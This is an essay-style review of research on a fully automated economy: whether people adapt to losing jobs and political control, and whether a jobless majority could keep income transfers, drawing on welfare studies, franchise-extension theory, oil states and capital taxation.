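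Checking that elections take place would not be enough. According to Qureshi, Hadshar thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy, and that the crucial question may be whether elections still matter.

| What to track | Sign of lost influence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after public opinion shifts | Opinion moves and policy doesn't | AI advisers may have shaped the opinion |
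| Policy after a change of government | The new government can't carry out its program | The program may have been unworkable |
| The largest fortunes | The same families or foundations hold them for generations | New owners may come only from other rich families |
| Unpopular decisions | Nobody manages to repeal them | There may have been few to repeal |
| Human oversight of AI systems | The overseers never overrule them | The systems may usually be right |

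*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls power concentration "extreme" when most people in the world suffer a severe and enduring loss of power. One bad decade in one country would not count. But by the time there is proof that a loss is enduring, it may be too late to reverse it.

Governments can run some tests much earlier. For example, officials who use an AI system to divide hospital budgets could try to change its priorities within a month without the supplier's help. If they failed, they would still have time to switch to another supplier.

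## Do people adapt to losing work and control?

The 99 in After with transfers each have 25 more to spend every year than they had in Before, but they have no jobs and less say over what happens around them. How they rate that exchange ten years later depends on which of the changes they have got used to. Life satisfaction in surveys will gradually fall if they take the money for granted but still miss their jobs, and rise if they get used to not working but still enjoy the money.

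No whole society has made this exchange, so the evidence comes from individuals who went through parts of it by winning a lottery, losing a job, retiring or receiving a basic income, usually while most people around them carried on as before.

### Getting used to money

The best-known evidence that people get used to money is a small 1978 study of lottery winners. The psychologist Philip Brickman and his colleagues compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, found through phone books. The winners had received about $1.2 million on average, in 2011 dollars, but were not significantly happier than the others.

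In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini had much better data. Sweden's statistics office surveyed 3,362 lottery players for them, between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared only players with the same chance of winning each prize, so luck alone determined who won a lot and who won little or nothing. They also published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, which kept them from picking the results they liked.

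An extra $100,000 after tax, enough to pay about $6,000 a year for 20 years, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary around the average.) The gain was small but did not fade. Among people whose lottery draw was at least 11 years in the past, the estimate was 0.058 standard deviations. Most of the gain seems to have come from greater satisfaction with their finances.

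The estimated gains in happiness and mental health were less than half as large and may have been zero. The old and new studies have similar results for happiness. Per $100,000 won, the Illinois winners were happier by 0.014 standard deviations and the Swedish winners by 0.016. Brickman's team asked about happiness, whereas the lasting gain in Sweden was in how people judged their lives as a whole. A hedonist would therefore expect the extra 25 to do little for the 99 in the long run, while someone who relies on life satisfaction would expect a modest permanent gain.

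Lindqvist and colleagues suggest that their results may be especially relevant to basic income because lottery winnings are unearned. But most of the Swedish winners kept their jobs and worked only somewhat less, and nobody could take the prize back. The prize also made them richer relative to their neighbors, whereas all of the 99 get the same raise at once.

Losing money seems no easier to get used to. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi followed people in a long-running German survey and found that life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. They were poor in a rich country, so part of their distress may have come from comparing themselves with others. Still, the finding gives little reason to hope that the 99 would get used to living on 10 in After without transfers.

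Basic-income trials resemble the transfers more closely because the money arrives every month. In an American trial by the research organization OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The recipients reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but most of these gains had faded by the second. They worked a little over an hour less per week than the comparison group. A German trial gave 122 people 1,200 euros a month for three years. According to results published in 2025, they were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group and worked about as much.

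The two trials differ on whether the benefits lasted, and neither can show how people feel about an income that permanently replaces work. All the recipients knew when the payments would end, so quitting a career would have been unwise.

### Getting used to having no job

People adapt to many misfortunes, but unemployment seems to be an exception. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used German surveys from 1984 to 2003 to follow people through six events: marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse, the birth of a child, a layoff and unemployment. The data included about 131,000 yearly answers from people aged 16 to 60, of whom 1,087 men and 1,019 women became unemployed during the surveys.

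The researchers compared each person with herself in other years, which matters because people who are already unhappy are more likely to lose their jobs. They estimated separate effects for the first year after an event, the second, and so on up to five years or more. If a woman's satisfaction is as far below her usual level in the fifth year of unemployment as in the first, she has not adapted.

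The answers were consistent with complete adaptation to layoffs and every other event except unemployment. Unemployed men in particular showed little sign of getting used to it. People seem to recover from losing a job more easily than they get used to being out of work. A layoff is a single event, and many people find another job afterward, whereas these unemployed people were still out of work at each interview.

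*Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. Life satisfaction dropped sharply when people became unemployed and then moved back toward its old level, but on average it did not fully recover, even after they found work again. Having been unemployed before did not make a new spell any easier.

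Andreas Knabe and Steffen Rätzel later attributed the lasting damage to fear. They found that people who had once been unemployed were less satisfied because they expected it to happen again, and that past unemployment made no difference after controlling for this expectation. The 99 would have no jobs left to lose, but if anyone could stop their transfers, they might fear losing those.

The results so far look bad for After with transfers, but they all measure life satisfaction. Knabe, Rätzel and two colleagues also asked long-term unemployed people how they had felt during the day. They were sadder than employed people doing similar things, but they spent more time on leisure and less on work, which most people do not enjoy much. Over the whole day, they felt about as good as people with jobs, even though they rated their lives as a whole much lower.

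The machinist might therefore have pleasant afternoons and still rate her satisfaction with her life at 5. A hedonist would say she has adapted, but someone who judges her welfare by her own overall rating would say she hasn't, and would want to know why that rating stays low when her days are fine.

### When the unemployed retire

One possible reason is shame. In most countries, adults who can work are expected to, and an unemployed person falls short of this norm every day. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed that people's well-being depends partly on how well they live up to the norms of their group. If so, retiring could make an unemployed person feel better even if her daily life stays the same, because retirees aren't expected to work.

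Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used retirement to test why joblessness hurts. Retiring should make unemployed people feel better if they suffer from breaking the norm that people should work, but not if they miss the work itself, the company or the routine. The German survey data from 1984 to 2009 included 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before they retired, and more than 2,000 who retired from a job.

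| | Life satisfaction before retiring | After retiring |
|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |

The incomes of the long-term unemployed rose by only about 6 percent when they retired. After accounting for changes in income, health and family life, Hetschko and colleagues found in *Changing Identity* that the life satisfaction of unemployed men rose about 0.4 points more than that of similar men who retired from jobs. Women in their first spell of unemployment gained almost nothing, though women with earlier spells did gain. This suggests that the social norm to work affects men more than women.

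People who retired from unemployment still reported lower satisfaction than people who retired from jobs, but most of that gap may have existed before they became unemployed. In a smaller group who had also been surveyed before they became unemployed, satisfaction averaged 6.31 in their last year of work, compared with about 7.2 or 7.3 for people who later retired from jobs. The smaller group averaged 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 after retiring.

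These numbers suggest that people can live contentedly without a job once nobody expects them to have one. But retiring also ends the search for work, among other things. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* reports that an average unemployed man gained about 0.3 points when he retired, and one who had been looking for a job gained nearly 0.7. Part of the job seeker's gain may have come from no longer having to apply for jobs.

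Retirement can also free unemployed people from the employment office's requirements. In a Finnish trial in 2017 and 2018, 2,000 unemployed people received 560 euros a month without having to look for work. In a survey with a low response rate, they rated their lives at 7.3 on average, compared with 6.8 for unemployed people on ordinary benefits. For many of them, the payment was little larger than the benefit it replaced, so the difference may come more from freedom from supervision than from money. The 99 would also be free of supervision, unless their transfers came with conditions.

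In 2011, Hetschko and colleagues concluded that the lasting harm of unemployment came solely from failing to meet the norm. On a later poster, they wrote that the loss of identity explains the harm "at least to some extent", which fits the evidence better. They also reported a larger gain among people who had not chosen when to retire, which makes it less likely that people simply retired when their lives were improving anyway.

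The hardest question for the 99 is whether a person can retire without having had a career. The Germans in the survey had usually worked for decades, and they needed at least 15 years in the public pension scheme to draw an early pension because of unemployment. The machinist could reasonably call herself retired at 50, but her daughter, who leaves school at 18 and never works, would need some other way to think of herself.

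### When joblessness is normal

If shame causes most of the harm of unemployment, that harm should shrink as more people lose their jobs, and there is some evidence that it does. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people in Britain was smaller in regions with more unemployment, and other researchers have found similar patterns in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured the local work ethic by support for cutting unemployment benefits in a referendum, and found a smaller well-being gap where the work ethic was weaker.

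The gap between the employed and the unemployed can shrink because people with jobs worry about losing them, even if the unemployed feel no better. And even in the worst-hit of these regions, most adults who wanted a job had one.

The people of Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its factory in the depression of the 1930s, came closer to the condition of the 99. One woman told the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues, who studied the town, that if she could get back to the factory, "it would be the happiest day of my life," and not only for the money. Hardly anyone in Marienthal could have looked down on her for being out of work. But the town was also poor, and its people had grown up expecting to work, so her unhappiness does not show how a well-paid generation raised without jobs would feel.

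*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in another place where joblessness is normal, the camps in Bangladesh that house Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. The refugees cannot legally take formal jobs. Only 11 percent of those sampled had worked in the previous month, and people in the sample spent about eight hours a day on naps, sitting idle and other leisure, not counting sleep at night.

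The researchers randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups for eight weeks. One group got a part-time job walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbors were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Another group got the same money without the job, as a generous fee for answering a weekly survey. The third group answered the survey for a small fee.

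The job raised an index of psychological well-being by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the small fee. Money alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are harder to influence by telling researchers what they want to hear. At the end, 69 percent said they would work another week for no pay. Most of them still preferred the unpaid work when the alternative was an easy activity that paid about $2.50, roughly what a typical participant had in savings.

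Nearly everyone in the camp was jobless, yet a little over seven hours of work a week still helped a good deal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that joblessness hurts only where it is unusual. Hussam and colleagues found that the workers felt more valuable to their families, but found little sign that the benefit came from meeting people or serving the community.

One defense of the idea is that refugees who had been farmers and shopkeepers a few years earlier may have brought their old norms with them. That would fit the paper's 2021 version, in which Hussam and colleagues reported that the gains were concentrated among men. Another is that having a job may bring status where so few people have one. If the second explanation is right, giving jobs to everyone would help each person less than giving jobs to a few. The experiment can't settle this, because it compared workers with neighbors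 who had no work.

The refugees were also poor and displaced, and many were depressed when the experiment began. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results elsewhere. The 99 have money, freedom to travel and plenty to do, so a choir or a garden might give them the benefits that the refugees could get only from a job.

### Fifty percent more money against a lost job

The lottery and retirement studies make it possible to put rough numbers on what the 99 gain and lose. Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that life satisfaction rises by 0.38 standard deviations for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. A standard deviation in their survey was 1.93 points, so the rise from 50 to 75 is worth

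0.38 × 1.93 × ln(75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.30 points.

The unscaled estimate of 0.07 points per $100,000 also gives 0.30 points, because an extra $25,000 a year is equivalent to a prize of about $417,000.

*Changing Identity* estimates the effect of joblessness by comparing people with themselves in years when they had a job, holding income constant so that its effect isn't counted twice. Two of the estimates are for unemployment as it is now, when other people expect the unemployed to work. The last is for jobless people whom nobody expects to get a job, because they retired from unemployment more than a year ago. The people in this group had not been unemployed earlier in their lives.

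| If joblessness feels like | Men: effect of having no job | Men: total with the raise | Women: effect of having no job | Women: total with the raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unemployment | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| Unemployment just before retirement | −0.29 | +0.01 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Retirement from unemployment | +0.21 | +0.51 | −0.03 | +0.27 |

If the 99 are about half men and half women, their average satisfaction falls by 0.10 points if joblessness feels like ordinary unemployment and rises by 0.39 if it feels like retirement. In WELLBYs, the unit British officials use, the group loses about 10 a year in the first case and gains about 38 in the second. How we judge After with transfers therefore depends less on the size of the raise than on how people come to regard adults without jobs.

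More money could make up for the stigma, but a man who loses 0.64 points from joblessness would need an income of about 119, rather than 75, to be as satisfied as he was in Before. Changing the norm would cost less, but no one knows how to do it.

The table is less reliable because it combines results from Swedish lottery players and older Germans, and because the two small figures for women (−0.16 and −0.03) are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Women who had retired within the past year reported a loss of 0.43, which would outweigh the raise. The figures also come from people who compared themselves with a working majority, so they leave out any effects on a town's clubs, schools and marriages when no one there works.

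In the same Swedish data, the estimated effect of the raise on happiness is only about 0.12 points and may be zero. If long-term unemployed people also feel about as good over the day as everyone else, a hedonist would instead find little difference in welfare between Before and After with transfers.

Nothing in the table makes up for the fall from 50 to 10 in After without transfers. By the same formula, that fall means a loss of about 1.2 points, far more than the gain from freedom from stigma. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the lottery data, which come from gains rather than losses.

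### Who should stop working, and when

Korinek and Juelfs incorporate these findings into economic theory. Their utilitarian planner phases out work for the least productive and least satisfied workers first, but must also consider what work provides apart from pay, such as structure, identity and company. They ask how much income a worker would need to be as well off without her job as with it. The answer would vary between workers as much as the equivalent incomes discussed earlier, since an income of 75 is more than enough for the packer who hated her job but too little for the machinist who loved hers.

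People like the packer may be common. Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup poll in which nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide were not engaged in their work. At the other extreme, no amount of money could compensate some people for losing their work. The planner would let them keep working even if machines made their output worthless, because the work is good for them. An unconditional basic income allows this, since people can collect it and still work.

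Governments have a reason to encourage work beyond what people choose for themselves only if it helps others or if people misjudge what it does for them. Korinek and Juelfs derive the right subsidy for a little more work, which in simplified notation is

subsidy = [E + (A − Â)] ÷ u′(c),

where E is the benefit to other people, A the worker's own benefit apart from pay, Â the benefit she expects, and u′(c) the value to her of an extra dollar. Suppose another hour of her work is worth $5 to others, perhaps because it keeps a workplace friendly, and $3 more to her than she realizes. She should then get a subsidy of $8 an hour. If instead she overrates what the hour does for her by $7, the formula gives a tax of $2.

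Research on adaptation shows whether people correctly predict how they will feel without work. Some may overrate work, dreading the loss of a job when they would be content within a year, while others may underrate it, quitting happily and becoming miserable within months. The German evidence suggests that underrating work is a real danger while most people still have jobs, and perhaps a smaller one once most people don't.

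This creates a problem for phasing out work one group at a time. The least productive workers would lose their jobs while everyone else still had one, which is when joblessness carries the most shame. By the figures above, men in the first group to lose work could lose 0.34 points, while those in the last group gained 0.51. The theory can account for this by counting the pressure that each working person puts on the jobless as a harm, which lowers E. Shortening everyone's work week might be a simpler remedy. The refugees benefited from seven and a half hours of work, and if everyone in a town worked one day a week, there would be no jobless minority to look down on.

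Korinek and Juelfs expect that in the long run, society could find better ways than employment to provide friendship, purpose and political stability. This is a conjecture. The best evidence for it is that many retired people have built good lives without employers, around grandchildren, allotments and committees. But the customs of retirement took a long time to develop, and young people have nothing similar for a life without work.

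### Giving up control

Work also affects people's sense of control. Hussam and colleagues' index included a measure of how much people thought events in their lives depended on themselves, and this rose among those who got the job. Losing control over how one's society is run is a different kind of loss, and there is much less evidence about it.

Laboratory experiments show that people will pay to make their own decisions. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Based on their own beliefs about who was more likely to be right, participants would have bet on themselves 56 percent of the time if they wanted only money. They did so 65 percent of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to keep control.

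Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found a similar premium in an experiment where one person could either choose a project or let someone else choose. They first found the point at which each participant was indifferent between deciding and delegating. Later they offered the same two sets of possible payoffs as lotteries, with no decision attached. Participants valued the payoffs from delegating about a sixth more highly than the payoffs from deciding, so they had been giving up money for the right to decide.

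If the 99 valued control over their society at 15 percent of their incomes, an income of 75 without control would be worth as much to them as about 64 with it, which is still more than 50. Control would have to be worth more than a third of their income for its loss to outweigh the raise from 50 to 75. But a right to bet on one's own quiz answers is a poor stand-in for a vote that counts. The true figure could be much higher, or much lower because most people pay little attention to politics.

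Surveys in which people choose between different lives give some reason to think it is high. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and two colleagues asked several thousand Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in aspects of well-being. One option might offer more of one kind of freedom but less happiness, for example. When the choice was about national policy, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power ranked near the top. These are stated preferences, and respondents did not have to give anything up to choose freedom.

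Some Swiss cantons make it much easier than others for citizens to force a referendum. Using a survey of about 6,000 residents, Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people in the more democratic cantons were happier, and that foreigners, who couldn't vote, benefited less than citizens did. This suggests that people value taking part and not only the policies that result. But later research that took more account of differences in language and religion between cantons did not find a robust relationship, so the result is too uncertain to rely on.

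None of these studies shows whether people adapt to losing control, because none followed the same people from before the loss until years after it. State takeovers of some American cities could offer a partial test. When Detroit and Flint ran out of money, Michigan put appointed managers in charge and took most powers away from the elected councils. Yearly surveys of the same residents before, during and after such a takeover would show whether they stopped minding. The test would be partial because residents kept their votes in state elections and could move to a town that still governed itself.

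## Would people without economic leverage keep their share?

People may get used to living without work on 75 a year, but the evidence on poverty suggests they are unlikely to get used to 10. How an automated society compares with Before therefore depends mostly on whether the transfers continue. Any measure that rises with each person's income ranks After with transfers above Before, and any measure that gives enough weight to the worse off ranks After without transfers below Before. The 99 can no longer defend the transfers by threatening to stop work.

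### How reliable the payments would have to be

Suppose the transfers have the same chance, p, of stopping for good each year. If they stop, the income of each of the 99 falls from 75 to 10 and stays there. In the version of Before used for comparison, each of the 99 and her descendants can be sure of an income of 50. Well-being in each year is the natural logarithm of income, and each person discounts future well-being at a rate r, here 3 percent a year.

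While the payments last, she is ahead of Before by ln(75 ÷ 50), or 0.41, each year. Once they stop, she is behind by ln(50 ÷ 10), or 1.61. After discounting, she can expect p ÷ r years without payments for every year with them. Gains and losses therefore balance when

p = r × ln(75 ÷ 50) ÷ ln(50 ÷ 10) = 0.03 × 0.252 ≈ 0.76 percent.

At that risk, the payments would last 132 years on average, with a 53 percent chance of stopping within a century. If the risk is any higher, After with transfers is worse than a secure Before. The threshold is this low because falling to 10 lowers welfare about four times as much as rising to 75 raises it, and because the fall is permanent. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

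| Change | Break-even yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76% |
| Discount rate of 1% | 0.25% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 1.3% |
| An extra dollar counts the same at any income | 1.9% |
| Inequality aversion (ε) of 2 instead of 1 | 0.25% |
| She cares only about the next 40 years | 1.5% |
| Transfers grow by 2% a year while Before stays at 50 | 1.6% |
| The 99 fall to 30 instead of 10 | 2.4% |
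| Payments resume after ten years on average | 3.3% |
| Before has its own 1% yearly chance of a permanent fall to 10 | 2.0% |

The last row matters because wage earners were never perfectly secure, and a fair comparison has to allow for the depressions and wars they lived through. The rows about falling to 30 and payments resuming suggest that a society could accept somewhat riskier transfers if people had savings or if voters could restore a lost payment.

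Past stability can't show that the risk is low enough. Norway became independent in 1905 and has been a democracy ever since, apart from the German occupation. But a country with the break-even risk would have a 40 percent chance of getting through 121 years without a collapse. To judge the risk, we need some idea of why powerful people share.

### Sharing power for fear of revolution

When nineteenth-century governments gave poor people the vote, taxes on the rich went up. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites agreed to this because they feared revolution. They could not prevent it with money alone, because everyone knew that the rich might stop paying once the danger had passed. Giving poor people the vote made future redistribution credible by letting them set taxes themselves.

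In their formal model, each year the elite either extends the vote or chooses a tax rate, and then the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy, so revolting is worthwhile only in years when the destruction is small enough.

We can put the example society into this model by supposing that the owner rules and the 99 can't vote. In a quiet year he pays nothing and each of them has 10. In a dangerous year, a revolt would give each of them 40 a year from then on, which would be possible even if it destroyed 96 percent of output. He can offer to raise them to 75, the most that taxes can provide, but he will stop paying as soon as things calm down. If a fraction q of years are dangerous, his offer is worth the same to them as a steady income of

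75 − 0.97 × (1 − q) × 65,

where 0.97 is the weight they give to next year. If one year in ten is dangerous, the offer is worth only about 18, so they would revolt. His best choice is to give them the vote, after which they will set the tax themselves and have 75 every year. But if more than about 45 percent of years are dangerous, the offer is worth more than 40, and he can pay them off and keep power.

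A frequent threat of revolt makes elites less likely to extend the vote, because it makes their promises of redistribution believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party, created a welfare state. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) adds that Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

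If automated police made revolt hopeless in every year, an owner who ruled alone would pay nothing in this model. But the model doesn't predict that existing democracies would lose their transfers, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites cannot take the vote back. Their reason is that excluding people is difficult once they have formed parties. This assumption leaves open whether the 99 would keep the vote once nobody feared them.

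British history fits the theory fairly well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. Some of that fall came from growth in the number of skilled workers rather than from redistribution.

Aidt's *Workers of the world, unite!* tests the theory more broadly, using two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938. It measures the perceived threat of revolution by uprisings in neighboring countries, which can alarm a government even when there is no unrest at home. The results support the theory. The study also found some evidence that wars led to voting reform. This may be bad news for the 99 if governments were rewarding the people who fought and future wars need few human soldiers.

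Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three possible reasons for reform besides fear of revolution: elites may have come to hold more democratic values, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, and the middle class may have pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to women's suffrage, but consider fear of revolution the main reason in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Women's suffrage is some of the best evidence that people can gain power without threatening a revolution, although the women who gained the vote did plenty of work that others needed.

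The theory is also hard to test by counting revolts because, as *Crisis without Collapse* points out, elites in the model always give up just enough to prevent one. A long peace could mean either that elites fear a revolt and concede enough to keep people satisfied, or that they have no reason to fear one.

### Elites who need nobody

According to Carvalho, European elites wanted to avoid unrest because it threatened their factories as well as their lives. They also wanted healthy and educated workers, so they had an interest in public schools and hospitals. If AI and robots replace the workers, elites lose that interest, and Carvalho sees no reason for them to support a basic income.

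Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, a steward to run the estate and a blacksmith to shoe his horses, and custom gave him obligations to them. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory and converts it to make household robots, which then grow the family's food and cotton on its own land. The family no longer buys anything, sells anything or employs anyone, so the government also loses its usual ways of taxing it. In the example society, the owner could take most of his 100,000 as goods his own robots make for him, and a tax on sales would collect little from him.

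Carvalho also expects AI to make protest less effective. He cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which then helped suppress it. Other people might lose interest in politics because they spend their time in virtual worlds made to suit them.

He presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. An unlikely outcome still matters because, by the break-even calculation, even a 1 percent chance each year would be too high on the original assumptions.

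Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI replaced ordinary people's labor, they would bring in little tax revenue for governments or profit for companies, and might find it harder to affect who stays in power. A government that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income might also fall behind a rival that didn't.

Both arguments show that elites would lose a selfish reason to share, but not that they would gain a strong reason to stop. The payments cost the owner about 6 percent of his income, and plenty of people give away that much voluntarily. But he and everyone who inherited the machines would have to keep giving for as long as the 99 needed it.

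### What happened in countries with oil

Drago and Laine take the name "intelligence curse" from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has little need for taxpayers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and political upheaval also contributed to this poverty, so it does not by itself show that mineral income makes governments neglect people.

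Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

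Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) overlook this difference in *Position* when they write that most citizens of oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Few children die in these countries, which makes the claim hard to believe.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt, which led its rulers and most other Gulf monarchs to build welfare states even though oil meant they didn't need their subjects' taxes. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

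Qatar and the United Arab Emirates suggest that people can keep a share even when others don't need their work. Foreigners do most of the work in both countries, but citizens receive most of the benefits. The economy would stop without foreign workers, yet each one has little leverage because the state can deport him. A citizen may do nothing the economy needs and still live well, because the ruler wants his loyalty.

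Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they had oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and began to keep far more of the money.

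If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who collects the income. Profits from AI would go first to companies, as oil profits used to. The danger that a government could ignore its citizens would grow as those companies supplied more of its revenue or merged with the state. Drago and Laine suggest watching for this. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

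Norway shows that a government can receive a lot of oil money and remain democratic. It had a stable democracy, working courts and honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

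Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend, whereas Norway's pays for public services. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, even though it was popular and the people who received it could vote. The state's supreme court later ruled that he was allowed to. Alaskans still had jobs, but if the 99 had their payments halved, they would have to live on 42.5, which is less than they earned in Before.

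### How far AI resembles oil

Like oil, AI takes a lot of capital, may be controlled by a few organizations, and could bring in money that doesn't depend on ordinary people's work. But it could be more dangerous than oil. A ruler funded by oil still depends on human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. Oil also runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and has begun to reform its treatment of women. AI keeps improving, so rulers would have less reason to prepare for a time when they needed people again.

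Other differences are more encouraging. An automated economy could produce far more per person than any oil state. Keeping an Omani comfortable took a large part of Oman's income of about $8,000 per head, while the example society produces over a million dollars per head. AI is also arriving in some countries whose democratic institutions are as old and strong as Norway's were when it found oil, though it is arriving just as early in China, which is not a democracy.

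The oil states therefore give some reason to expect that a strong democracy would keep paying and that a dictatorship might not. They can't show how a democracy would fare if machines also replaced its army and civil service, because that hasn't happened in any oil state.

### Why sharing might become easier

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. High taxes on earnings now discourage people from working hard or starting companies. If machines did all the work, a government could tax the income from them without that effect. People also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so a government might be able to take much of it without making other rights less secure.

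The example society supports the point about cost. In Before, taxing the owner could not have raised the 99 to 75 each, because that would have cost 2,475 and he had only 1,000. In After, raising them to 75 takes about 6 percent of his income.

Countries already support many people whose labor has little market value. Trammell and Ho mention the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. They suggest that such payments can last because each taxpayer helps fund a legal system that makes the others pay, and each expects to be penalized for stopping.

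Support for the elderly is evidence that people can keep a share without being needed, but the elderly are a favorable case. They vote in large numbers, many of them paid taxes for decades, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day, whereas the owner doesn't expect to become one of the 99. Support for disabled people is closer to the situation of the 99, although anyone can become disabled, and the cost falls on a large working population.

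Trammell and Patel think political power could stay widely shared because it can rest on the ability to disrupt things as well as on being needed for production, and that ability might remain widespread after people are no longer needed. They hope society could deliberately preserve enough of it for ordinary people to demand a say, but not enough to cause a disaster. They compare this to how some people started going to the gym when physical work no longer kept them fit.

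A reader replying below their essay doubts that this would work. Disruption would mostly hurt people rather than machines, and a state that feared its population would have a reason to control it more tightly. Surveillance could also stop a revolt before it began. These are strong objections to relying on the power to do harm, and that power would also make the 99 a danger to one another. The objections are weaker against a legal power to say no, such as a vote that officials must respect or a right to withhold something the owner wants.

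Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful, by developing AI that helps workers instead of replacing them and by giving each person AI systems that serve that person's interests. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to keep labor scarce and valuable forever, because rising wages increase the reward for building machines that replace workers. If they are right, efforts to keep people useful could still give voters time to secure their share in some other way.

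### When the machines can leave

To tax the owner, a government has to stop him from moving his machines elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect this to become harder, because a factory needs workers today, but robots could run one in an empty desert, or perhaps at sea or in space. Fast growth would also speed up the move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and he then puts all his new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the other country will have twice as much of his capital as the one that raised its tax after around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this will take less than a year.

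In the example, suppose the owner would lose 3 percent of his income by moving. The government can then take no more than 3 percent from him, or about 3,193. This gives each of the 99 about 32, which leaves each with 42 instead of 75. They are worse off than in Before, even though the machines produce just as much and the government wants to help them.

Governments could keep capital from moving to low-tax countries by agreeing on a common tax. In 2010 the United States forced Swiss banks to give up much of their secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that did not report American clients. Rich countries can pressure tax havens because the havens have small economies, but Trammell and Patel warn that in an automated world, the country with the lowest taxes might attract so much capital that its economy outgrew all the others. They hope that AI will make international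 agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope tenuous.

Taxing large inheritances might reduce saving by less than taxing the living would. About half of what people leave behind is money they kept in case they lived longer, so taxing that money after they die may not change how much they save. Trammell and Patel would use such taxes to top up small inheritances. A single inheritance tax of 51 percent, paid in shares when the owner died, would give the 99 a majority stake in the machines.

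Another way around the problem is to tax AI where people use it. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI companies use to measure and bill for their services. With a 10 percent tax, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the money even if the computers were abroad, so poorer countries without data centers could benefit too.

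Companies might underreport their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the firms that supply the computing power to check the count. If the count couldn't be verified from outside, they propose applying an average rate for that kind of model and, as a last resort, inspecting the model's internal workings. People who run AI on their own machines would be harder to tax.

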